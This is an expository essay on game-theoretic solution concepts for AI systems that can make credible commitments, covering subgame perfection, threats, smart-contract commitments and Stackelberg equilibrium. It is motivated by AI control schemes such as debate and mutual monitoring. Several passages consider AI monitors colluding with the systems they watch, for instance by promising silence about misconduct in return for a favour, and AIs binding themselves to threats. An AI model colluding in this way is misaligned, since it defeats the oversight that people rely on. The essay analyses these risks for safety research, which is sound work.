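# Solution concepts for interactions among AI systems that can make credible commitments

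## Games, equilibrium and credible threats

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on what the others do. A solution concept is a rule for selecting which outcomes to expect in such situations. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a UK AI Security Institute list of open problems for outside researchers, includes the question of which solution concepts are correct for interactions between AIs. The institute, a research body within the British government, suspects that "subgame perfect may be too narrow when AIs can credibly signal commitment." Subgame perfect equilibrium is the standard solution concept for games in which players move one after another. It discards any threat or promise that a player would not want to carry out when the time came. This rule would seem not to fit an AI system that could prove to others that it had no way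 of backing down.

The Institute has a practical reason to ask. UK AISI's *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025), a forum post with the same list, links the list to the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million for research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) and control (keeping them safe to use even if they do not). Some proposals in that field set AI systems against each other. In one, they monitor each other's work. In another, called debate, two systems argue before a judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's false claims. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists debate among the oversight methods that might reach further than direct human evaluation.

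Such schemes depend on the two systems not making a deal with each other. A monitor that could strike a binding deal with the system it watches might gain more by staying silent than by reporting honestly. A solution concept that counts a promise as credible only if its maker will want to keep it rules out many such deals. But UK AISI thinks an AI may be able to make a commitment believable by sharing some of its code or its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). If so, a safety argument that uses this solution concept could rest on a wrong prediction.

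### Players, payoffs and Nash equilibrium

The players in a game are the parties that make choices. A strategy is a complete plan for what a player will do at every point where it might have to choose, including points that play may never reach. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) gives the basic argument for predicting that players will play one. If everyone believed a prediction that was not a Nash equilibrium, at least one player would do better by departing from it, so the players could not all go on believing it. This argument does not help choose among Nash equilibria when a game has several.

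The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs (the row player's first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player that defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Each player therefore defects whatever it expects of the other, and both get 1 when they would rather have 3. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, which is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off.

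Mutual cooperation is also individually rational, meaning that it gives each player at least as much as that player can secure when the others try to hold the payoff down. A player who defects always gets at least 1, and an opponent who defects can hold any player to 1, so in this game every payoff of 1 or more is individually rational. The outcome (3, 3) is also better for both players than mutual defection, but it is not an equilibrium. Much of the interest in commitment comes from the hope of reaching this outcome.

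### A threat, solved from the end

The threat game takes its shape from one that Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, used to study credibility; the text is a research agenda of the Effective Altruism Foundation. A Threatener demands something of a Target and announces that it will do harm if the Target refuses. The Target moves first. With the Target's payoff written first, the game can end in three ways:

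- The Target gives in: 2, 2.
- The Target refuses and the Threatener drops the threat: 4, 0.
- The Target refuses and the Threatener carries out the threat: −4, −1.

A game tree is a diagram of such a game, with a branching point for every choice and payoffs at the tips. A subgame consists of one choice in the tree and everything that can follow it, provided that every player who moves in that part knows that play has reached it. The two subgames of the threat game are the whole game and the Threatener's choice after a refusal.

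Backward induction solves a game tree from its last choices to its first. After a refusal, the Threatener gets 0 if it drops the threat and −1 if it carries it out, so it drops the threat. The Target can anticipate this, so it refuses, which brings it 4 instead of the 2 it would get by giving in. The predicted outcome is (4, 0), with no harm done and nothing extorted.

*Subgame Perfection*, a textbook chapter, proves that backward induction finds a Nash equilibrium in every finite game whose players see all earlier moves. The proof works up from small game trees to larger ones. Each opening move leads to a smaller tree, and once all of these are solved, the opening player chooses the branch that gives it the highest payoff. Nobody can gain by deviating within a branch, because play there is already in equilibrium, and the opening player cannot gain by switching branches, because it has already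 chosen its best one.

Backward induction does not find every Nash equilibrium, though. Written as a table of strategies, the threat game looks like this:

| | Threatener would carry it out | Threatener would drop it |
|---|---|---|
| **Target gives in** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Target refuses** | −4, −1 | 4, 0 |

In the Nash equilibrium just found, the Target refuses because the Threatener would drop the threat. In another Nash equilibrium, the Target gives in because the Threatener would carry out the threat. The Target then prefers giving in, which yields 2, to refusing, which yields −4. The Threatener has no reason to change its plan for responding to a refusal, because it gets 2 whatever that plan is when the Target gives in. Giving in can be the Target's better choice even if it is unsure what the Threatener would do. If it believes the Threatener would carry out the threat with probability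 *p*, refusing yields 4 − 8*p* on average, which is less than 2 when *p* exceeds one quarter.

### Why Selten excluded the empty threat

A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in every subgame. If the Threatener plans to carry out its threat after a refusal, and the other player gives in for that reason, their strategies are not a subgame perfect equilibrium. In the subgame after a refusal, only the Threatener has a move left, and it would get −1 by carrying out the threat but 0 by not doing so.

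The economist Reinhard Selten introduced the idea in 1965. *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1974) explains that he wanted to exclude equilibria that prescribe disequilibrium behaviour in subgames that play never reaches. The Nash test allows such behaviour because it does not affect the player's payoff. As long as the Target gives in, the Threatener never has to carry out its plan to hurt itself. Yet the Target gives in only because of that plan. If the Target refused, the Threatener would have to choose between 0 and −1, and its earlier announcement would not have changed either payoff.

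Selten also noticed that the table hides the difference. Both equilibria pass the same check there, and only the tree, with its order of moves, tells them apart. He concluded that the table was an inadequate basis for the problem. (The name came late. Selten had first called these equilibria "perfect", decided that this was premature because some difficulties about unreached parts of a game remained, and kept "subgame perfect" for the original idea.)

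Economists often see the same structure in markets. *Subgame Perfection* gives the example of an established café that threatens a coffee van with a price war. If the van stays away, the café gets 5 and the van gets 1; if the van comes and the café tolerates it, each gets 2; if there is a price war, both get 0. Once the van has parked, the café would rather tolerate it and get 2 than start a price war and get 0. The van's owner knows this, so the van comes despite the threat.

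The same reasoning rules out promises, and this matters more for cooperation. Myerson considers a Prisoner's Dilemma that the same two players play twice. With the payoffs above, one player might promise to cooperate in the second round if the other cooperates in the first, and to defect otherwise. If the other player believed this promise, it would cooperate in the first round. Defecting there would gain it 2 (5 instead of 3) but lose it 4 in the second round, where it would get 1 instead of the 5 it could have got by defecting against a cooperator. But the second round is the last, so the player who made the promise does better by defecting then, whatever happened in the first. Backward induction therefore rules out the promise, and with it the cooperation in the first round. In a single round with simultaneous moves, the only subgame is the game itself, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame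 perfect.

Subgame perfection is known to predict people's behavior poorly in the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In the subgame perfect equilibrium, the proposer offers as little as possible and the responder accepts. Real responders typically reject unfair offers, which the Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda treats as equivalent to carrying out the threat in the threat game. The agenda adds that AI systems might behave similarly if people remain involved in their decisions, or if training among other agents gives them humanlike habits. These rejections are weaker evidence against subgame perfection than they look, because a responder who dislikes unfair treatment may prefer rejecting the offer to receiving a small sum, in which case the amounts of money are not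 the true payoffs. The experiments do show that an analyst who writes down the wrong payoffs can mistake a credible threat for an empty one.

### Commitment, signal and cheap talk

A threat or promise is credible when others have reason to believe that its maker will carry it out. Some threats are credible without any commitment. If harming the Target brought the Threatener 1 instead of −1, backward induction would predict that the Threatener would carry out its threat, so the Target would give in. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) distinguished threats of this kind, in which the maker only informs the other side of its incentives, from threats that the maker has no incentive to carry out either before the event or after. He wrote that to make the second kind of threat, the maker must find a way to commit itself.

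A commitment removes some of a player's later options, or makes them so unattractive that the player would no longer take them. In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Saying that he will go no higher achieves little, since the seller knows what the house is worth to him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he prefers to refuse it. A seller who understands this can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

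Schelling names two weak points in the example. The seller might pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. And if the seller never learns of the bet, the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. A commitment device, then, is anything that irrevocably fixes a player's later action, and it influences others only if they can see it. The answer to the Institute's question depends partly on whether a Threatener with such a device is still playing the threat game or a different game with an extra move at the start.

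Cheap talk is at the other extreme. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defines it as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. It can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe a firm that must give a worker, Sally, either a demanding or an undemanding job without knowing her ability. If Sally is happiest in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the firm can believe her. But suppose the demanding job gives her a payoff of 2 whatever her ability, while the undemanding job gives her 0 if her ability is high and 1 if it is low. She would then claim high ability in either case, so the firm would learn nothing from her claim.

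A signal can convince the firm that Sally has high ability when her word alone does not. A signal is evidence about the sender, and in its classic form it is an action that the wrong type of sender would lose by imitating. Sally gains 2 from convincing the firm if her ability is high, but only 1 if it is low. If an examination takes effort equivalent to 1.5 in either case, she benefits from taking it only if her ability is high, so the firm can infer high ability from a pass.

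Both of the report's games resemble the case in which Sally's word is worthless. A Threatener wants the Target to expect harm whether or not the Threatener would carry out the threat. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma wants the other to cooperate whatever it plans to do itself, because the other's cooperation raises its payoff from 0 to 3 if it cooperates and from 1 to 5 if it defects. Announcements alone should therefore have no effect on players who care only about these payoffs.

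The Institute's phrase "credibly signal commitment" covers two separate abilities, binding oneself and showing others that one is bound. An AI system that discloses its code gives evidence of how it will act, but it has not bound itself if it can switch to other code afterwards. Theorists who study program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the others' programs, usually assume that players have both abilities. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda shows how this assumption can fail, using the example of two robots that play a Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. Each robot may read the other's program and see that its output is "cooperate", but still have no proof that this output controls the other robot's finger. The agenda also suggests that AI may make credibility harder to achieve in some respects, since AI systems lack the signs of intention that evolution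 gave people, such as visible anger.

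## Is the solution concept wrong, or the description of the game?

UK AISI gives its suspicion about subgame perfection in one sentence and does not spell out the argument. The argument concerns the base game, which is the interaction as it stands before anyone adds a means of commitment. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Subgame perfection excludes any plan containing an action that its maker would not want to take when the time came.
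2. AI systems may be able to bind themselves to such plans.
3. Other parties may be able to verify that an AI system has done so.
4. Therefore subgame perfection, applied to the base game, misses outcomes that would occur.

Game theorists usually reply by accepting the conclusion but blaming the choice of game, since an analyst who knows that players can commit should not be solving the base game. Some of the premises are less secure than others, so we check them before turning to this reply.

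### How secure the premises are

The first premise is true by definition, but it covers fewer cases than one might expect. UK AISI gives Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 work on program games as an example of a different solution concept, and the best-known result of that work concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single round of that game, the subgame requirement rules out no Nash equilibria, so dropping it would still not yield cooperation. If commitment makes cooperation possible there, Nash equilibrium of the base game is also too narrow.

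The second premise looks more plausible for software than for people. Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007) observe in *Commitment and Extortion* that if nobody can reprogram a software agent during an interaction, the agent is in effect committed to its specification. But the agent's operator may be able to reprogram it. Suppose a company operates the Threatener and shares its payoffs. Once the Target has refused, the company would gain 1 by overriding the program and dropping the threat. So the commitment holds only if nobody is both able and willing to change the program in time.

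Smart contracts come closer to meeting this condition. These are programs that run on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) describes them as able to hold funds and open to inspection by anyone at any time. A Threatener could keep its option of backing down but pay a deposit into such a contract that it would forfeit if it dropped the threat, like the bet of Schelling's house buyer. Any deposit above 1 would be enough, since carrying out the threat lowers its payoff by only 1. The contract would still need a reliable way to register whether the Threatener had carried out the threat, which is easier for a payment on the same ledger than for an event in the outside world.

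Commitment can also proceed in small steps. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe a kind of disarmament in which players take turns giving up options, each checking that the other has taken its step before taking the next. They suggest that some versions would be more natural for AI systems than for people, because the players could commit to lines of code in turn.

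The third premise is the most doubtful. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists several obstacles to commitment through source code: the other side may be unable to inspect all of it, someone may modify it afterward, and imperfect information may prevent a complete check. Even when agents can read each other's code, they may not be honest. In experiments described in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), language-model agents with this ability sometimes cooperated and sometimes deceived each other. Clifton expects an agent's credibility to depend on how well others can interpret its inner workings. He suggests that agents becoming harder to interpret may want to commit early, while their overseers can still understand them well enough to believe them.

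The argument needs this premise because a device that the Target cannot see does not help the Threatener, just as Schelling's buyer gains nothing from a bet that the seller never hears of. If installing such a device takes any resources, the Threatener will not install it.

### Putting the commitment into the tree

The standard reply is associated with Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens, who took the classical view in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (1986) that a game should describe the real situation in full. On this view, the game tree contains every opportunity to commit, every repetition and every chance of error. If a player can bind itself, the tree should include that as a move. Subgame perfection then applies to the larger tree as it did to the smaller one.

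The threat game shows the effect. Suppose that before the Target answers, the Threatener can install a device that will carry out the threat automatically after a refusal, and that the Target can see whether it has done so. With the Target's payoff first, as before, the two branches work out like this:

- **With the device**, a refusal leads to harm, so the Target chooses between 2 and −4. It gives in, and the outcome is (2, 2).
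- **Without the device**, the players are in the base game, so the Target refuses and the outcome is (4, 0).

At its new first move, the Threatener therefore compares 2 with 0 and installs the device. The subgame perfect outcome has changed from (4, 0) to (2, 2) under the same definition of subgame perfection. No player has to act against its own interest. The Threatener wants to install the device, and after that it has no choice left to make. It would still want the device at any price below 2. The price matters in practice because running a smart contract takes work by the computers that maintain the blockchain, and *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) points out that this work is not free.

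The new outcome is the same one that Selten's rule excluded from the base game. Harrenstein and colleagues explain the connection with an example. Row chooses between top and bottom, Column chooses between left and right, and Row's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

If Row moves first and Column replies, Column's best reply to either move is left. Row can foresee this, so it chooses top, and both get 2. Column would prefer the outcome in which it gets 3, and could try to reach it by threatening to answer top with right and promising to answer bottom with left. If Row believed this, it would choose bottom and get 1 rather than choose top and get 0. But the threat is not credible, because once Row has chosen top, Column would rather play left and get 2 than play right and get 0.

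Now suppose that Column can commit to its replies before Row moves. Harrenstein and colleagues note that a plan for replying to each of Row's moves is the same mathematical object as a conditional commitment. The only difference is that Column now fixes the plan first. Backward induction then selects the plan it previously ruled out, because Column gets 3 from it and less from any other. They call a set of such commitments, each optimal given those already made, an "extortion". They propose extortion as a separate solution concept, but they also point out an equivalence between extortions and backward induction solutions. Their concept therefore supports the standard reply instead of competing with subgame perfection, at least where players commit in a fixed order.

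Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach turn the reply into a general procedure. In their model, a player that deploys a contract makes a "cut", which removes some of its own later options from the game tree. A cut must leave at least one option at every point that play can still reach, and it must treat alike any points the player cannot tell apart. There are infinitely many possible contracts, but a finite list of cuts is enough because contracts that leave the same options open are equivalent for the other players. The analyst draws one copy of the game for each cut, joins the copies under a new first move, and solves the whole tree by working backward from the end.

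The Threatener has only one choice to restrict, so its threat game has three copies. If it keeps both options, or gives up the option of carrying out the threat, the outcome is (4, 0). If it gives up the option of dropping the threat, the outcome is (2, 2), so it gives up that option. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove that adding one move that lets a player give up options in this way always produces that player's Stackelberg equilibrium, the outcome when that player commits first and the other sees the commitment and gives its best reply.

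A base game can leave out repeated interaction as well as commitment devices. Clifton notes that agents may also become credible by repeatedly making good on their claims. Suppose two players expect to repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma indefinitely, and each plans to cooperate until someone defects and then to defect forever. Conitzer and Oesterheld mention that this pair of plans is subgame perfect if the players care enough about the future. With the payoffs used here, a player that defects gains 2 once (5 instead of 3) and then loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Cooperation is therefore stable if each player gives the next round at least half as much weight as the current one. The players cooperate without a commitment device, and the analyst can explain this without a new solution concept by describing the game as repeated.

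The history also favours the reply. Schelling recalled in 1993, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he had hit on the idea of strength through self-binding as a graduate student, while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the 1944 book that founded the field, though not the book itself. According to Myerson, most game theorists in the 1950s studied what groups of players could achieve together, and their models left out questions of commitment. Selten remarked in 1964 that Schelling had raised important questions about how people commit themselves to threats and promises, and that this approach had assumed them away. He introduced subgame perfection the following year. The concept therefore arose from attention to commitment, and an analyst who uses it and thinks a threat is binding must say what binds it.

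### What the reply leaves unsettled

Schelling was not satisfied with this kind of answer. In a passage that Harrenstein and colleagues quote from *The Strategy of Conflict*, he granted that theorists could absorb threats, commitments and promises into an enlarged "supergame". But he denied that anyone could learn about these tactics from games already reduced to a table, and he wanted a theory of the moves themselves. A game tree partly answers this objection because it preserves the order of moves and shows who can see what. However, the enlarged threat game includes the device only because the analyst thought of it, and the definition of subgame perfection doesn't help the analyst decide which devices to include.

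In *Trees and Extensive Forms* (2005), Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger define noncooperative game theory, the branch to which subgame perfection belongs, as the theory of games with complete rules. They admit that in applications such games are no more realistic than a perfect vacuum, but defend them as a benchmark, like the vacuum physicists use to study gravity. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because a little air hardly affects a falling stone, while leaving a single move out of the threat game can reverse its outcome.

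The order of moves can reverse it too. Suppose the Target can also install a device, one that makes it refuse every demand. If it does so first, the Threatener can see that a device of its own would only bring it −1, so it does not install one. The prediction then depends on who can commit and when:

| Who can install a visible device | Subgame perfect outcome |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 4, 0 |
| Only the Threatener | 2, 2 |
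| The Threatener, then the Target | 2, 2 |
| The Target, then the Threatener | 4, 0 |
| Both at the same moment | 2, 2 or 4, 0 |

An analyst studying two AI systems might not know which row applies. Van Damme and Hurkens (1993) raise a similar worry in *Commitment robust equilibria and endogenous timing*, where they ask whether the rules of real situations are rigid enough to prevent players from committing themselves. They discuss a test that Robert Rosenthal proposed in 1991 for two-player games. An equilibrium passes if neither player could do better by moving first and letting the other see its move.

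Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma passes Rosenthal's test, because a player that moved first would get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Neither equilibrium of the threat game passes. In the equilibrium where the Target gives in, the Target could raise its payoff from 2 to 4 by committing to refuse. In the one where the Target refuses, the Threatener could raise its payoff from 0 to 2 by committing to do harm. The test therefore gives no prediction for the threat game, though it shows that any prediction will depend on who can commit. The test is also limited to commitments to a fixed strategy, whereas a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma could get 3 instead of 1 by committing to cooperate if and only if the other did.

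Even an analyst who knows every possible commitment may be unable to solve the enlarged game. A player with ten two-way choices in separate branches can keep both options or remove either one at each choice, which gives 59,049 possible commitments. A second player with a contract might respond differently to each. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove that finding the subgame perfect equilibrium is PSPACE-hard when the number of contracts is unlimited, so no efficient general method is known. They also give a fast method for games with two contracts in which players see all earlier moves. Players who cannot compute an equilibrium may well not play it, so the hardness result weakens the standard reply as a guide to behaviour, though it does not make the reply wrong.

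A further difficulty arises when each side's commitment depends on the other's. Two conditional commitments may contradict each other, so that no outcome satisfies both. Harrenstein and colleagues therefore impose an order of moves, which a game tree requires. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger distinguish between complete and consistent rules. The rules of a game are complete if it is clear at every point who can do what. Complete rules can still be inconsistent if some combination of strategies leads to no outcome or to more than one. Their example is a game played in continuous time, but circular commitments cause the same problem.

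Theorists can avoid this problem by allowing only programs that always end in an action and having both players submit them at the same time. This produces a well-defined game, so the standard reply still holds. But the players make only one simultaneous move, so the subgame requirement no longer rules out any Nash equilibria.

The hardest case for the reply is an agent that carries out its threats without ever having bound itself. Training might leave an AI system with a habit of keeping to its plans, even though nobody chose the habit in order to influence a Target. There is then no commitment move to add to the game tree. A defender of the reply could instead change the payoffs so that this Threatener prefers carrying out its threat. That is reasonable if there is independent evidence of the preference. If the only evidence is that the system carried out the threat, the same method would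 make any behaviour subgame perfect, and the concept would rule nothing out.

The defender could also treat the designers as the players. Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that theorists do this with program games, where the designers choose the programs and ordinary concepts such as Nash equilibrium apply to their choice. They add that this approach relies on the designers being rational and doesn't address how the agent itself should learn or reason. The approach also offers little help with a habit that no designer chose.

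### Three different complaints

The claim that subgame perfection is too narrow for AI systems could mean three things, each needing different evidence: that it does not describe how they behave, that analysts apply it to the wrong game, or that it holds in the right game but barely narrows down the outcome.

The solution concept is wrong about an agent if the agent, as Threatener, carries out a threat when it could still back down and would get more by doing so. The payoffs must reflect everything the agent cares about, so rejected offers in the Ultimatum Game do not settle the question for people, who may care about more than money. A device that carries out the threat automatically is not evidence against the concept either, because the Threatener no longer has a choice at that point.

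The objection that the game is described wrongly fits UK AISI's wording best, since the institute refers to AIs that can "credibly signal commitment". Judging by the threat game, the objection is correct. The remedy is to find out what the systems can commit to and redraw the game tree accordingly, which doesn't require giving up subgame perfection.

The remaining objection is that the better game tree may still have too many equilibrium outcomes. Van Damme and Hurkens give an example in which two players get 2 each if they both choose one option, 1 each if they both choose the other, and 0 if they fail to match. If either player had to move first, it would choose the better option and the other would follow. Now suppose each player has two periods in which to act, so that a player who waits can see what an early mover did. It is still an equilibrium for both players to commit to the worse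 option in the first period. A player that expects the other to do so gets 1 by doing the same, 1 by waiting and then matching it, and 0 by committing to the better option.

Van Damme and Hurkens show that every equilibrium of the original game in which the players do not randomise is also a subgame perfect outcome of the two-period game. In their example, only stricter solution concepts select the better option, and they describe some of these concepts as having an evolutionary flavour. Richer conditional commitments widen the range of outcomes further. *A commitment folk theorem* reports that such commitments can support the same set of payoffs as indefinite repetition. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that set runs from mutual defection to mutual cooperation and includes outcomes in which one player gains far more than the other.

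The distinction matters in practice for a safety scheme in which one AI system monitors another. Suppose the monitor promises to keep quiet about misconduct in return for a favour. If its developers worry that it will keep promises it is free to break, they need to test what it does after receiving the favour. If they worry that it can bind itself, they can look for the means, such as a contract with a deposit or a way to prove what code it runs, and try to remove them. But if silence and honest reporting are both equilibria even in a complete description of the game, subgame perfection gives no reason to expect honesty, and the scheme has to be safe even when the monitor stays silent.

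## Committing first: Stackelberg equilibrium

Commitment is easiest to analyse when only one player can commit. That player, the leader, chooses a strategy first, and the follower sees it before choosing its own. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader makes the commitment that gives it the highest payoff, given how the follower would respond to each possible commitment, and the follower plays its best response. The concept is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market in which a dominant firm acts before its rival.

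In the threat game, leading would only let the Threatener choose which of two Nash equilibria the players reach. In other games, a leader can reach outcomes that don't occur in any Nash equilibrium of the base game.

### Giving up the better move

Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, works through a game with these payoffs, the leader's first:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
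| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays U, which gives it 1 more than D whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out, so it plays L. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore (U, L), where both get 1.

Suppose the leader commits to D and the follower sees this. The follower gets 1 from R and 0 from L, so it plays R, and the leader gets 2. Merely announcing D would not have worked, because the follower knows that the leader would gain 1 by switching to U, whatever the follower chose.

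The leader can do better still with a mixed strategy, which picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities. If the leader plays U with probability *p*, the follower expects *p* from L and 1 − *p* from R, so it plays R as long as *p* is below one half. The leader's expected payoff is then 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, which approaches 2.5 as *p* approaches one half.

When *p* is exactly one half, the follower expects 0.5 from either reply. Analysts usually assume that a follower with tied options picks the one the leader prefers. The result is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) describes as the standard solution concept for these games. Here it gives the leader 2.5. The assumption is harmless in this game because the leader could lower *p* very slightly and make the follower strictly prefer R. It matters more if the follower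 gets the same payoff whatever anyone does. The leader's payoff then depends on how the follower breaks the tie, and no small change in the leader's strategy can give the follower a reason to choose one reply over another.

A mixed commitment works because the follower knows the odds but not the draw. If the leader instead tossed a coin and then visibly committed to U or D, the follower would reply to the result, and the leader would average 1.5. A mixed commitment is therefore harder to prove than a commitment to D. An AI system would have to show the code that sets the odds, keep the draw hidden, and be unable to draw again. Once the follower has played R, the leader gets 3 from U and only 2 from D, so it would prefer to discard any draw of D.

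Mixing can also reduce the Threatener's expected loss if a threat fails. In the threat game, the Target gives in if it expects harm with a probability above 0.25, so a device that carried out the threat with probability 0.3 would be enough. If the Target refused by mistake, the Threatener's expected payoff would be −0.3, compared with −1 under a device that always carried out the threat.

### Computing the best commitment

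Conitzer agrees that solving an enlarged game tree gives the right answer for mixed commitments, but finds it awkward because the leader's first move now has infinitely many branches, one for every value of *p*. Rounding the probabilities does not help much, because a leader with ten actions would still have more than four trillion possible commitments when restricted to whole percentages.

In 2006, Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a method that works directly on the table. For each reply the follower might give, it finds the leader's best mixture for which that reply is the follower's best. It then picks the mixture that gives the leader the most. In the game above, L is a best reply when *p* is at least one half, and the leader then gets *p*, which is at most 1. R is a best reply when *p* is at most one half, and the leader then gets 2 + *p*, which is at most 2.5. So the leader chooses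 an even mixture.

Each of these searches is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently even when it is large. Nobody knows a comparably efficient method for finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. But Conitzer and Sandholm also showed that finding the best commitment is NP-hard with three players, or with two players who have private information about their payoffs, so an efficient general method probably does not exist.

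This bears on whether Stackelberg equilibrium is a separate solution concept or just subgame perfection applied to a bigger game. Conitzer compares it with correlated equilibrium, in which each player receives a private signal recommending an action and nobody gains by ignoring it. Theorists could treat correlated equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of a game with added signals, but they usually study it as a separate concept because that is easier. He wants to keep both views of Stackelberg equilibrium for the same reason. If he is right, objections to the solution concept and objections to the game can sometimes be about the same mathematics.

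### When leading helps

A leader that can commit to mixed strategies does at least as well as it would without leading. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved this in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* for finite two-player games, including those with ties. Because ties can leave the leader with a range of possible equilibrium payoffs, they compared ranges and showed that the leader's range is at least as high as both the range of its Nash payoffs and the range of its correlated equilibrium payoffs.

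If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader gets at least its payoff in its favourite Nash equilibrium. It can commit to its strategy from that equilibrium, and the follower's equilibrium strategy is still a best reply. The leader also does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium. Conitzer points out that in a correlated equilibrium both players must want to follow their recommendations. A committed leader can't disobey, so only the follower's incentives restrict what the leader can choose.

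Leading can hurt a player who doesn't mix. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who visibly commits to rock will lose to paper, while one who commits to playing each option a third of the time breaks even on average. In zero-sum games like this one, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the best mixed commitment gives the leader exactly the payoff it would get in a Nash equilibrium.

*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that, in games without certain kinds of ties, if the best commitment is to a single action, that action and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium. So if the best commitment gives the leader more than any Nash equilibrium, it must be a mixture of actions. In Conitzer's game, committing to D beats the Nash payoff, but it is not the best commitment.

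A leader that can commit only partially may do worse than one that can't commit at all. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) studies a leader that can restrict itself only to certain sets of actions, without fixing which action in the set it will take. If these sets are separate intervals that together cover all its actions, its payoff lies between what it would get from full commitment and from simultaneous moves. With other collections of sets, it may get less than its lowest equilibrium payoff in the simultaneous-move game. This can happen only if the leader must rule out some actions, because otherwise it could keep all its options open and play the simultaneous-move game. An AI system whose design forces it to reveal some restriction on its behaviour, but gives it little choice over which one, could be in this position.

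The follower also has to see the commitment clearly, since even slight noise in what it observes can remove the first mover's advantage, according to *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995). This problem does not arise in some of the security games Conitzer describes, in which a defender allocates guards among targets and an attacker picks one to attack. If guards who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it, each of the defender's best commitments is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so the defender can use the same strategy without knowing whether the attacker has seen it.

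In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the leader gains nothing by committing first. Suppose it commits to cooperate with probability *q*. The follower expects 3*q* from cooperating and 1 + 4*q* from defecting, so it defects whatever *q* is. The leader then gets 1 − *q*, which is highest when *q* is zero, so both defect, as they would without commitment. In Conitzer's game, only the leader has an action that is better for it whatever the other player does, and giving up that action changes the follower's reply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the follower has such an action too, so no unconditional commitment by the leader can change its reply.

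The leader needs some way to make the follower's payoff depend on what the follower does. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) lets the leader also commit to payments that depend on the outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a leader could commit to defect and to pay the follower 1.1 if it cooperates. The follower would cooperate, since defecting would give it only 1, and the leader would be left with 3.9. Commitment thus avoids mutual defection, which is bad for both, but the result isn't fair. The follower gains only 0.1 compared with mutual defection, while the leader gets more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

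### Several contracts

If several players can commit, the outcome depends on the order in which they do so. In Conitzer's game, the column player gains nothing by committing first. The row player would answer any commitment with U, so the column player would choose L and both would get 1, as in the Nash equilibrium.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach model such situations with smart contracts that cut branches from the game tree. Players with contracts make their cuts in turn, and later players see the earlier contracts. The first contract can depend on the second. They show that two contracts, one for each player, correspond to a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader announces how it will respond to each strategy the follower could choose.

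Such a rule can be much more powerful than a fixed commitment. Suppose the column player in Conitzer's game must act first, and the row player has already bound itself to answer L with D and R with U. The column player gets 0 either way. If it breaks the tie in the row player's favour, the row player gets 3, the highest payoff in the table. Answering R with D one time in a hundred would remove the tie and still leave the row player with 2.99. (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach consider only contracts that remove options outright, so this last refinement goes beyond their model.)

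They also measure how hard it is to solve games with contracts:

| Number of contracts | Players see all earlier moves | Some moves are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One | Efficient method known | NP-complete |
| Two | Efficient method known | At least as hard as two-stage logic problems |
| Three | Conjectured to be NP-complete | At least as hard as three-stage logic problems |

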